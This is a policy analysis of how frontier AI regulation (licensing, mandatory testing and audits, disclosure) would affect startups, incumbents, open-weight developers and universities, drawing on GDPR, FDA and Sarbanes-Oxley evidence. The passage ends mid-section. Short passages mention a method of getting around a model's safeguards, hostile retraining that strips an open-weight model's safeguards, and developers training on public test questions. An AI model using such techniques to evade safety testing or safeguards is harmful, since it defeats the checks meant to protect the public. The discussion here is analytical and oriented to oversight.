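Apps and online advertising depend unusually heavily on personal data, but Demirer and colleagues studied a wider range of companies. They used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare companies in the EU with similar American ones. Two years after GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison group. The researchers inferred that GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 22%, with smaller increases for larger companies. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what most companies spend.

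The two figures are easy to confuse. *How privacy rules meant to protect consumers may hurt small businesses* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) reports an analysis in which compliance raised costs by more than 20%. If that analysis is the cloud study, as seems likely, the figure is the increase in the cost of data, which is at least 35 times the increase in total costs.

Even the lower figures are uncertain. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026) objects that GDPR regulates computing on personal data as well as storing it, so a change in the ratio of the two can't measure the law's cost. The paper also points out that American investment in AI rose sharply in 2018, which could explain much of the gap in cloud use. The largest falls were in manufacturing, where one would expect a privacy law to matter least.

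Several studies have found that GDPR did little or no harm to companies. *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper by the French data protection regulator, CNIL, cites one study in which technology companies' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales didn't fall, and another that found no negative effect on European publishers of online content compared with American ones. CNIL enforces GDPR and has an interest in the law's reputation, but it accepts that large companies find compliance easier.

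GDPR also created demand for software to track consent and document how companies used data. Investment in privacy and data-security startups rose, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*. The increase was too small to offset the decline elsewhere. Martin and von Grafenstein add that American companies came to dominate the new industry, so European startups gained little from it.

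In their own review, they concluded that GDPR has significantly harmed innovation in Europe, though they had expected modest effects and so began with the working title "Much Ado about Little?". In the venture capital studies they cite, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 22% to 25% relative to American trends, with larger effects on younger companies. Total innovation held up at least until 2020, but companies shifted slightly from novel products towards improved versions of existing ones, and smaller and younger companies accounted for the shift.

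The evidence that rules often cost small firms more is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review that draws lessons for India, similarly treats the heavier burden on small firms as the robust finding and describes the overall costs as smaller than either side's rhetoric suggests.

### What carries over to frontier AI

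GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, while the frontier proposals would cover a handful of developers. A few thousand dollars in legal fees can stop a solo phone app developer, but not a company that can afford a $70 million training run. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 47% fall in new apps to such companies.

GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, and 38% of the surveyed German developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. In the formula, GDPR reduced R as well as adding F. A disclosure mandate would leave a frontier developer's product and sales largely alone, so it would probably deter entry less than GDPR did. Licensing is more like GDPR, since a delayed release also means lost revenue. For outside audits, a closer comparison is probably the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that tightened checks on companies' accounts.

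In other respects, the GDPR studies may understate the effect. Six years after GDPR took effect, nearly 80% of German companies in one survey had not fully implemented it, so the studies partly measure the cost of incomplete compliance. A small business among 20 million can hope that nobody checks, but a regulator watching ten frontier developers would soon notice if one ignored a rule. Each developer would therefore probably have to pay the full cost of complying.

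Buyers of AI models seem likely to behave as the website owners did. A bank that wants to use an AI model worries about its own regulators and customers, so it may prefer a supplier with a large legal department and enough money to pay for mistakes. A frontier rule that made such buyers more nervous could reduce a startup's sales even if the startup fell below the compute threshold.

A clear rule could also help small developers compete. Cautious buyers currently have little way to check whether an unfamiliar developer's model is safe, so they rely on reputation, which newcomers lack. If every developer had to publish a standard safety report and have an independent assessor check it, a startup could show buyers the same kind of evidence as Anthropic or Google.

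GDPR offers little support for this idea so far. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical paper that tested whether the law had increased trust, and its result was negative. CNIL is more hopeful, citing research that links compliance to better security and greater consumer confidence. But GDPR is a poor test of what a clear rule can do, because it sets out broad principles that each company must interpret. A supplier's compliance can't reassure customers much if the supplier isn't sure what the law requires, and about 80% of the German companies surveyed called legal uncertainty a major difficulty.

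The extra trust would also have to bring in enough new sales to cover the cost of compliance. A developer that keeps half of each additional dollar of sales as profit needs $10 million in new sales to recover a $5 million compliance cost. That is 0.05% of revenue for the company earning $20 billion and 20% for the one earning $50 million. A startup might well gain that much if large buyers would otherwise refuse to consider it. An open-weight developer that gives its model away and sells nothing else would have no new sales to offset the cost.

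## How would licensing affect newcomers and incumbents?

A developer that needs a licence has to wait before it can sell anything, and officials may turn it down, whereas one that pays a fixed compliance cost can keep selling while it pays. For a startup with one product, the wait and the risk of refusal can easily be a greater burden than the paperwork.

### A $500 million model and a one-year wait

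Suppose a startup and an incumbent have each finished a model that would be worth $500 million if it went on sale today. Applying for a licence costs $20 million and takes a year. The startup has an 80% chance of approval, and its investors want a 25% annual return. The incumbent has been through the process before, so it has a 95% chance of approval, and it can raise money at 10%.

Call the model's value today V, the chance of approval p, the yearly cost of capital r and the cost of applying c. Then:

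value left = (p × V) / (1 + r) − c

The licence leaves the startup with 0.8 × 500 / 1.25 − 20, or $300 million, and the incumbent with 0.95 × 500 / 1.10 − 20, or about $412 million. The startup loses 40% of the model's value and the incumbent loses about 18%.

| | Startup | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from waiting a year | $100 million | $45 million |
| Loss from the risk of refusal | $80 million | $23 million |
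| Cost of applying | $20 million | $20 million |
| Value left | $300 million | $412 million |

The cost of applying is only a tenth of the startup's loss, so waiving fees for small firms would not help the startup much. A faster decision would help much more. If the wait were one month, the startup would lose about 25% of the model's value and the incumbent about 10%.

Investors decide whether to fund a model before it exists. If the model costs $350 million to build, the incumbent and the startup each expect to gain $150 million without a licensing rule. With the rule, the incumbent still expects to gain $62 million, but the startup expects to lose $50 million, so it doesn't build the model.

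These numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions overstate the burden on the startup. For example, a developer that was refused a license could fix the problem and apply again. But the example also leaves out the salaries the startup must pay while it waits, whereas an incumbent can cover its own salaries from sales of its existing models.

Those existing models also protect the incumbent's sales. Suppose $200 million of its $500 million would come from customers who would otherwise have kept paying for its previous model. It keeps those sales whatever happens to the application, so its loss falls from $88 million to about $61 million. It also keeps any customers who would have switched to the startup during the year. A licensing law that let existing models stay on sale would therefore give incumbents an advantage that no newcomer could have.

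The example also assumes that a model keeps its value for a year, which is doubtful when the price of any given level of performance is falling so fast. If the wait halved the model's value, the startup would keep $140 million, a loss of 72%, and the incumbent would keep $196 million, a loss of 61%. A slow licence would then badly hurt both companies, but the startup's relative disadvantage would be smaller.

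### Evidence from medical devices and drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves, before companies can sell them. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device with the companies that followed. Approval took 7.2 months (34%) longer for pioneers, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. By her rough calculation, the delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

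Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, although one might expect pioneers to wait longer because their technology is harder to assess. Approval times fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a study of medical software, describes her distinction between uncertainty about how a product works and uncertainty about what an application should contain. The second seems to have caused much of the delay.

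If the first applicant for an AI licence also waits longest, that applicant would usually be an incumbent at the frontier, and a startup a year behind could use the guidelines that came out of the incumbent's application. But Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers in new device markets. That fits with delay being harder on firms that are short of money, though small firms may lead less often for other reasons. Licensing could still leave followers fairly well off while discouraging the few startups that might have competed at the frontier.

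Drug approval has the opposite pattern. Earlier studies found that the first companies to enter a drug market got through the process faster than later ones. Stern (2013) explained in an online discussion of her research that this extends the time a pioneer has the market to itself, whereas the device process shortens it. So licensing can favour either pioneers or later entrants, depending on how officials run it.

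Licensing can also reduce the number of new products for everyone. Sam Peltzman's 1973 study examined a 1962 American law that required companies to prove a drug worked before selling it. Before the law, a company could normally start selling a drug after 60 days unless officials objected, but afterwards it needed their approval. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half. Fewer new drugs also appeared in countries that hadn't changed their laws, so the 1962 law probably caused only part of the fall.

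More recently, Rogers (2023) compared established types of medical device for which the FDA had loosened regulation with types for which it hadn't. Looser rules led to more and better new devices, more firms entering the market and lower prices for the procedures that used the devices. Innovation increased most among small firms and firms with little experience of regulation, and serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not rise significantly. *Regulating the Innovators*, a summary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the remaining rules forgo benefits of up to $55 billion a year. This upper limit assumes the same relationship would hold for about 2,500 other types of device.

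Rogers's results on small firms probably carry over to AI better than his results on safety. The FDA had years of experience with the devices it deregulated, and it presumably chose ones it thought were safe. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that has new capabilities.

A year may also be too low an estimate of the wait. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that devices take a median of 19 to 22 months to get through the European Union's approval process. Much of that time is spent on steps before the technical review starts and on issuing the certificate after it ends. These figures may be too high because they come from an industry survey whose respondents chose to take part, but they suggest that hiring more technical experts wouldn't remove the whole delay.

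An American AI licensing office could easily have similar trouble. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the July bill gives its new Commerce Department office a long list of duties without the funding and hiring authority to perform them. Those duties don't include approving models, which a licensing office would have to do.

### Open-weight developers

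An open-weight developer can't change or withdraw a model after release, because everyone who has downloaded the weights keeps them. An official who approves the release of weights by mistake therefore can't correct the mistake later, as they could with a model that runs on the company's own servers. Users can also train away an open-weight model's safeguards, so the official has to judge what the model could do without them. The official could reasonably demand more tests and refuse more often than for a hosted model.

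Suppose the startup in the example wants to publish its weights, and this lengthens its wait to 18 months and lowers its chance of approval to 60%. It would keep about $195 million of the $500 million, a loss of 61%. This assumes that giving the model away doesn't reduce its value to the startup. If it does, the loss would be larger.

A licence that also covered adapted models would be far worse for small developers. A developer who spends $10,000 adapting a published model to Welsh legal documents would not spend $20 million applying for permission to share it.

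An agency could reduce the problem by licensing in stages. A developer might first offer the model on its own servers, then publish the weights six months later if nothing had gone wrong. Those months of use would give officials better evidence than any test before release, but a startup would still have to wait to publish the weights and would need enough computing power to serve customers in the meantime.

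Another argument is that holding back weights achieves little. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) estimates that open models are less than a year behind the frontier, so banning one model only delays the problem. This is a strong argument against refusing a licence for weights no more capable than those people can already download from China. It is weaker at the frontier, where a delay of several months could give software companies time to repair flaws before attackers had the same tools. If so, licensing open weights does the most good at the frontier, where there are few small developers to harm.

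### Academic labs

Few academic labs would need a licence, though a university consortium using a national supercomputer might. The formula isn't useful in that case because the project has no sales, so V is zero in money terms.

For academic researchers, the main difficulty would probably be the wait for permission. A doctoral student or a project on a three-year grant can't accommodate a one-year delay as easily as a company's product line can. By the time permission arrived, the student might have graduated or another group might have published the result. A $20 million application would also exceed almost any academic AI project's budget.

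An agency could exempt research from licensing. American medical device law similarly lets investigators test unapproved devices on patients under supervision. For AI, the exemption could cover models that never leave a secure research facility. But companies describe much of their work as research, so an exemption based only on purpose would be easy to abuse. And if training a model is dangerous in itself, it isn't much safer when a university does it.

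An exemption also wouldn't bring back published weights if licensing led companies to stop releasing them.

### Regulatory capture, from Stigler to Sacks

Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the regulation meant to restrain it. George Stigler set out the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry with political influence will often prefer limits on entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Licensing is the most direct limit on entry among the four options, so Stigler's theory gives more reason to be suspicious of an incumbent that asks for licensing than of one that asks for disclosure.

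On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal a week later. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic had been the only major AI lab to support SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers.

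The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast and Amodei answered on X. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. Sacks replied that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval while China's developers carried on.

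The best test of both positions is which companies a proposed law would cover. The July FRONTIER Act has the kind of exemptions Amodei described, though it isn't Anthropic's bill. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit once they have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. An outside body would continuously assess developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Anthropic, which now spends almost that much in a single quarter, would almost certainly have all these duties. Nearly all startups would have none, though a lower compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations, would cover more of them.

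So Sacks's charge looks weak for the typical startup, but it is stronger for a company that might seriously threaten Anthropic. A challenger that spent $1 billion to reach the frontier would face a yearly audit once its revenue passed $50 million. Kahn notes that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, which is 1,300 times that threshold. Anthropic has also published its own safety framework since 2023, so it would have to do little new to comply with a law that requires one.

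Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would create the queue that Sacks predicts, because neither makes developers wait for approval. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would create one only if officials could block a model's release until it passed.

Kahn mostly sides with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though its food safety rules are probably easier for big chains to follow. The comparison works well for developers behind the frontier but is not much help at the frontier, where there are far fewer companies.

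### The White House and Mythos

In 2026 the federal government began to control the release of frontier models without a licensing law. That spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities. Officials feared that the wrong people would gain access, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that risked worsening its already poor relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

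The administration then considered making reviews mandatory but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Trump postponed signing even a voluntary order because he thought it might hinder America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June asked developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing but also sets up the government benchmark that a licensing system would need.

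Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its more widely available sibling. The controls nominally targeted foreigners, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing access for everyone. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the order was based on a method of getting around the model's safeguards. Fable returned within weeks, after a government lab tested a new safety filter.

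OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. There was no public list of them and no way to apply to join. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI said this shouldn't become "the long-term default". The government agreed to a general release on 8 July.

That delay was 12 days, which would cost the startup in the earlier example about $4 million, compared with $100 million for a full year. The uncertainty is probably more harmful than the delay. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The government finished a framework in early August but did not publish it, and in mid-October Conner still couldn't establish which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Investors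 who can't tell whether a startup will wait 12 days or a year may well assume the longer wait. Stern's findings suggest that publishing the requirements would be a cheap way to help.

Letting officials decide who gets a license also gives politicians power over companies, almost the reverse of Stigler's worry. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, warns that a president could block one company's model while approving one from a rival, perhaps a company in which he or his family had invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly warns that officials who control a company's access to revenue can extract concessions from it.

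The known cases all involve Anthropic and OpenAI, so there is no direct evidence on startups. Anthropic lost the most, which is a reason to doubt that licensing always helps incumbents. But Anthropic had other models to sell while Fable was unavailable, and it had lawyers and could contact officials directly. A startup with only one model would have no income if that model were unavailable for several weeks.

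### Stopping a model without a licence

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give the government a lawful way to stop a dangerous model without a licensing system. An order would require an imminent catastrophic risk, which means roughly a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

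According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. After a hearing, the developer could go to federal court in Washington. A developer that disobeyed an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

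This would cost the startup in the example far less than a licence. Suppose it had a one-in-twenty chance of receiving a 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final one. The 135-day delay would reduce the model's value by about $40 million, so the expected loss is about $2 million, compared with $200 million under licensing. This estimate leaves out lost customers and the chance that the Secretary renews the order. A startup could also run out of money before it won its case. The power would apply to any developer above 10^26 operations, however small its revenue.

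The saving comes with a loss of safety, because a licence can stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it, whereas an emergency order depends on somebody noticing the danger in time. The bill gives the Secretary some help by requiring a very large developer's outside assessor to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but smaller developers would have no such assessor. An order that arrived after a model's weights had been openly released would be nearly useless.

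The July bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could then repeat the June export controls only by citing a different reason. The sponsors revised the bill in November. Orders to correct a specific fault could be a useful addition to the power to suspend. A startup that could keep selling its model while correcting the fault would avoid most of the cost of a delay.

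## How would mandatory testing and audits affect different developers?

Under a testing mandate, a developer can usually release its model once it has done the required work, so a startup is less likely to be refused permission than under licensing. The cost depends partly on whether the rule requires evaluations, which test what a model can do, or audits, which check whether the company follows its own safety rules. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, while an auditor might check whether the company ran that evaluation when it said it would and what it did about the result.

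### What a developer pays for

Several costs of mandatory testing and audits are mostly fixed per firm. Designing an evaluation can take biologists or security specialists months, because they have to write realistic tasks and decide what score would be worrying. The developer can then reuse the tests until its models become too capable for them. It also needs permanent staff who can interpret results and work with outside testers. If those testers need to examine an unreleased model, the developer has to give them access without making the model easier to steal, which might require a supervised secure room.

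Developers must pay to test each model, though the computing can be cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) had nine models make 21,730 attempts at tasks in areas such as coding and customer service. This cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. Tests for dangerous capabilities cost more when specialists must spend weeks trying to find out how much a model can do, or when volunteers must do laboratory work with and without the model's help. The developer pays again whenever it changes a model enough to need a new test.

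Only a small part of the cost rises with use. A developer with more customers has more attempted misuse to investigate, for example.

In an invented example, a startup earns $50 million a year and releases two versions of its model, while an incumbent earns $20 billion and releases ten.

| Cost | What it depends on | Startup | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing evaluations | Fixed per firm | $2 million | $2 million |
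| Expert staff | Mostly fixed per firm | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Secure access for outsiders | Mostly fixed per firm | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Running and repeating tests | Number of versions | $2 million | $10 million |
| Total | | $6 million | $14 million |
| Share of revenue | | 12% | 0.07% |

The startup's burden is about 170 times heavier as a share of revenue. In reality the incumbent would probably design more tests and hire more staff, which would narrow the gap.

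The table leaves out the cost of delay. If testing held up the $500 million model from the licensing example for a month, the startup would lose about $9 million and the incumbent about $4 million. A month's delay could therefore cost the startup more than all the testing. Developers can avoid some of the delay by testing early versions during training, but a rule that requires outsiders to test the finished model makes that harder.

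### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers

The July FRONTIER Act relies mainly on audits. Under the U.S. House text, a "large" developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The thresholds for "large", $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, cover the previous 36 months combined and include affiliated companies, so a developer could qualify with average revenue of only about $17 million a year.

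The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially followed its own safety framework and on how well its internal controls work. The auditor doesn't have to test any models, but the framework must cover how the developer uses an outside party to assess its models' risks. A large developer would therefore probably have to pay for some outside testing too.

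A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. The verifier must judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, which is much harder than judging whether the developer followed them. It reports at least every six months, and the Under Secretary can order extra assessments, for instance after a serious incident. The developer has 14 days to explain in writing how it will fix any problems. The bill requires the developer to "retain" the verifier, which presumably means paying it.

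The duties are cumulative, so the largest companies would pay for both the auditor and the verifier. A frontier developer below the $1 billion spending threshold would need neither. The sponsors' November revision may change these details.

### Illinois and the aviation proposal

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of whether the largest developers comply with their own safety policies. The developers presumably pay for these audits, as companies do for financial audits. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, over opposition from a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, which Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes as a sign that frontier companies don't expect compliance to be burdensome.

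OpenAI and Anthropic's endorsement of the law is decent evidence about its cost to them, but not about its cost to a newcomer. They probably didn't endorse it to raise rivals' costs, because it doesn't apply to smaller rivals.

An audit of this kind also costs less if a company promises less. A startup with a three-page safety policy gives its auditor little to check, whereas Anthropic's long one could keep an auditor busy for months. This saves the startup money, but it also gives every developer a reason to keep its policy short. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having the Under Secretary set minimum contents for frameworks, which would raise the cost for developers that had planned to promise the least.

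*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, proposes the most demanding of the three designs. He argues that the government should regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risks.

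The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The essay doesn't specify who would pay them. A public agency could test for free or charge a fee, while private testers would probably bill the developer. The essay also doesn't propose a minimum revenue, so a startup with one model above the threshold would need the same tests as Google.

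In aviation, the FAA lets large manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying their aircraft. If an AI regulator copied this, an incumbent with a big safety team could check its own models, while a startup without one would have to hire outsiders. Amodei insists on third-party checks, which would make both companies use outsiders, though this would cost the incumbent more than checking its own models.

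### What Sarbanes-Oxley audits have cost

Listed American companies already face a requirement similar to the FRONTIER Act's annual audit. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Unless the company is exempt, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

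The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, compared audit fees in a 2006 report. Companies with a stock market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, about nine times the median of $0.13 for companies worth more than $1 billion. These fees cover the whole audit, and small companies paid proportionately more even before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so section 404 of the Act explains only part of the gap.

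*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Peter Iliev, Journal of Finance, 2010) isolated the section's own effect by comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold. Companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares had to comply from 2004, while smaller ones could wait. Compliance almost doubled audit fees. On balance, it reduced the market value of small firms, although it also led managers to report earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended.

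The cost fell after regulators told auditors in 2007 to concentrate on the riskiest controls. In a survey the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published in 2009, the average yearly cost of complying with section 404, including staff time, had dropped from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. In 2025 the GAO reported that a company's audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when it lost its exemption from the outside audit.

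If a frontier audit cost $2.33 million a year, that would equal about 0.7% of average yearly AI spending for a developer that had just become "large" under the FRONTIER Act. That seems very unlikely to stop anyone from entering the market. The audit would cost 14% of revenue for a developer with $17 million in annual revenue, but total spending is the better comparison because a company at that stage is mostly spending its investors' money.

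Frontier audits could easily cost more than this at first. Financial auditors had decades of accounting standards and a large profession to draw on, whereas few people have audited a frontier developer. Even at five times the SEC's average, though, the cost would be about 3.5% of the developer's AI spending. The figures cover only audits of procedures, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of testing a model for biological risks.

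### Waiting for an auditor

Incumbents have their own evaluation teams and already know the outside evaluators. Five of them had testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation by June. A newcomer has to find an evaluator, agree on confidentiality terms and explain its systems from scratch. If evaluators are scarce, they may also prefer incumbents, which can pay more and whose models probably matter more for public safety.

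The July bill would give a new developer 90 days to hire an auditor after it first qualifies as large, or until a year after enactment if that is later. The developer could keep selling its model while it looked for one. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a startup that was 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million. A prosecutor would presumably seek a smaller penalty from a company that had tried hard to find an auditor, but the bill doesn't require this.

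Oddly, the bill protects only the very large developers from a shortage of verifiers. They don't have to hire one until a year after the government first licenses a verifier with room for a new client. The clause on annual audits has no similar delay, though adding one would be simple.

A shortage of testers would do more damage under a rule like Amodei's if the rule required testing before release. A three-month wait for a tester would cost the startup in the licensing example about $27 million and the incumbent about $12 million. The startup would then face many of the problems of licensing even if it was certain to pass.

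It is hard to guess how long a shortage of verifiers would last. Fathom, which supports independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. High fees would attract people into the work. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, which should make insurance cheaper and encourage more verifiers to apply for licences.

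On the other hand, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and many of the people who understand frontier safety have worked in that industry or taken its money. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. With perhaps six very large developers as customers, the market may not support many competing verifiers. Apparently in anticipation of this, the bill would require the GAO to report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

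### Testing a model that anyone can modify

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can test the model together with its safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens. The developer of an open-weight model has to estimate what the model could do after a capable person has removed the safeguards and tried to make it dangerous.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, including by letting them browse the web for biology tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that these versions still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk.

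Doing such a test well requires people who are good at reinforcement learning and enough computing power, both of which OpenAI had. A small lab might have to hire another company to attack its model, or do the test badly and get a falsely reassuring result. Even a good test can become outdated, because somebody may find a better way to train the model a year later, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

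Publishing a model's weights can also require extra work. The July bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first offered a model on its own servers and then published the weights would therefore have to report on it twice. The second report could be short if the developer had tested for the worst case at the start.

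Open-weight developers do save money on some testing. Once the weights are public, outside researchers can test the model without a secure room or a confidentiality agreement, and many will do so for free. Their tests can't replace testing before release, but they could replace some of the repeat tests that a closed developer would have to organise.

### Universities as testers

Few universities would have to submit a model for testing. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty applies only to developers with both high revenue and high AI spending. A large university has far more than $50 million in revenue but won't have spent $1 billion on AI in three years. A threshold based only on compute, like the one in Amodei's essay, could cover a university consortium that uses a national supercomputer, and the consortium would then have to find several million dollars for testing.

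A testing mandate would give many academic labs a source of income. The July bill lets a licensed verifier subcontract parts of an assessment to specialist organisations, and a university biosecurity group is an obvious candidate. Giving such a group access to an unreleased model wouldn't count as deploying it, so the developer wouldn't have to publish a release report first.

The conditions of subcontracting may deter some academic labs. A subcontractor takes on the verifier's obligations, including its conflict-of-interest rules, which could be a problem for the many academic groups that accept grants or free computing from AI companies. Developers could also impose confidentiality requirements, which would be harder on doctoral students than on professors because students need results to publish. Some labs might also lose researchers to the verifiers, which would need the same skills and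 could probably pay more.

### Free tests and shared results

Much of the fixed cost in the table could be avoided, because developers don't each need their own set of questions about pathogens. If a public body designed one good set and let everyone use it, the startup's bill would fall from $6 million to $4 million. If the public body also ran the tests for free, the bill would fall to $2 million, or 4% of revenue.

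Free testing would save the incumbent $12 million and the startup $4 million. Each would still have $2 million in costs, so the ratio of the startup's burden to the incumbent's, measured as a share of revenue, would rise from about 170 to 400. That increase is misleading, because the startup would be better off. Its survival depends on its own costs, and the incumbent's savings are too small to change how it competes. An agency that objected to subsidising companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could charge them a fee based on revenue.

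Congress has considered paying for some of this. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year to continue setting standards and to build and oversee the verification programme, according to IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Divided among 20 developers, that would be $5 million each, but the same budget would also have had to cover the centre's other work. In June, the House Science Committee separately advanced a bill by Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

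S. 2938, the Senate bill, goes further by having the Department of Energy run the tests. The department would try to break through each model's safeguards and give the developer a formal report on the risks. A startup wouldn't have to design the tests or find a tester. But no one could deploy a covered model, or release it as open source, without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. One day's minimum fine would be 2% of the startup's yearly revenue and 0.005% of the incumbent's.

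Public testing also doesn't remove the risk of delay. If the agency had too few staff, it would probably test the most capable models first, leaving the startup at the back of the queue. A deadline would help, especially if developers could release their models whenever the agency missed it, but an overworked agency would then let some models through untested.

If the questions in a shared test are public, developers can train their models on them, by accident or on purpose, and the scores become a poor measure of what the models can do. The public body would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, so designing the tests would be a continuing expense.

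The cheapest solution for a startup that adapts someone else's model is to rely on the original developer's test results. If Amazon had already shown that an open-weight model couldn't help make a biological weapon even after hostile retraining, a startup that adapted the model to legal work would learn little by repeating the test. Safeguards would still need retesting, because even retraining for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A sensible rule might let the startup reuse the worst-case results but require a quick check that the safeguards still work.

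The July bill is unclear about how far a developer can rely on earlier test results. It counts the computing used in the original training run together with any later modification, so on one reading, a startup that spent $10,000 adapting a published frontier model would become a frontier developer. The startup would be too small to need an audit but would have to publish a report when it released the adapted model. The Under Secretary could make reporting much easier by accepting a reference to the original developer's tests.

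## How much of a burden is disclosure?

A developer under a disclosure mandate does not have to wait for an official or an outside tester, so the burden is mainly paperwork. How much paperwork depends mostly on whether the developer meets the law's definition of large.

### What developers must write and report

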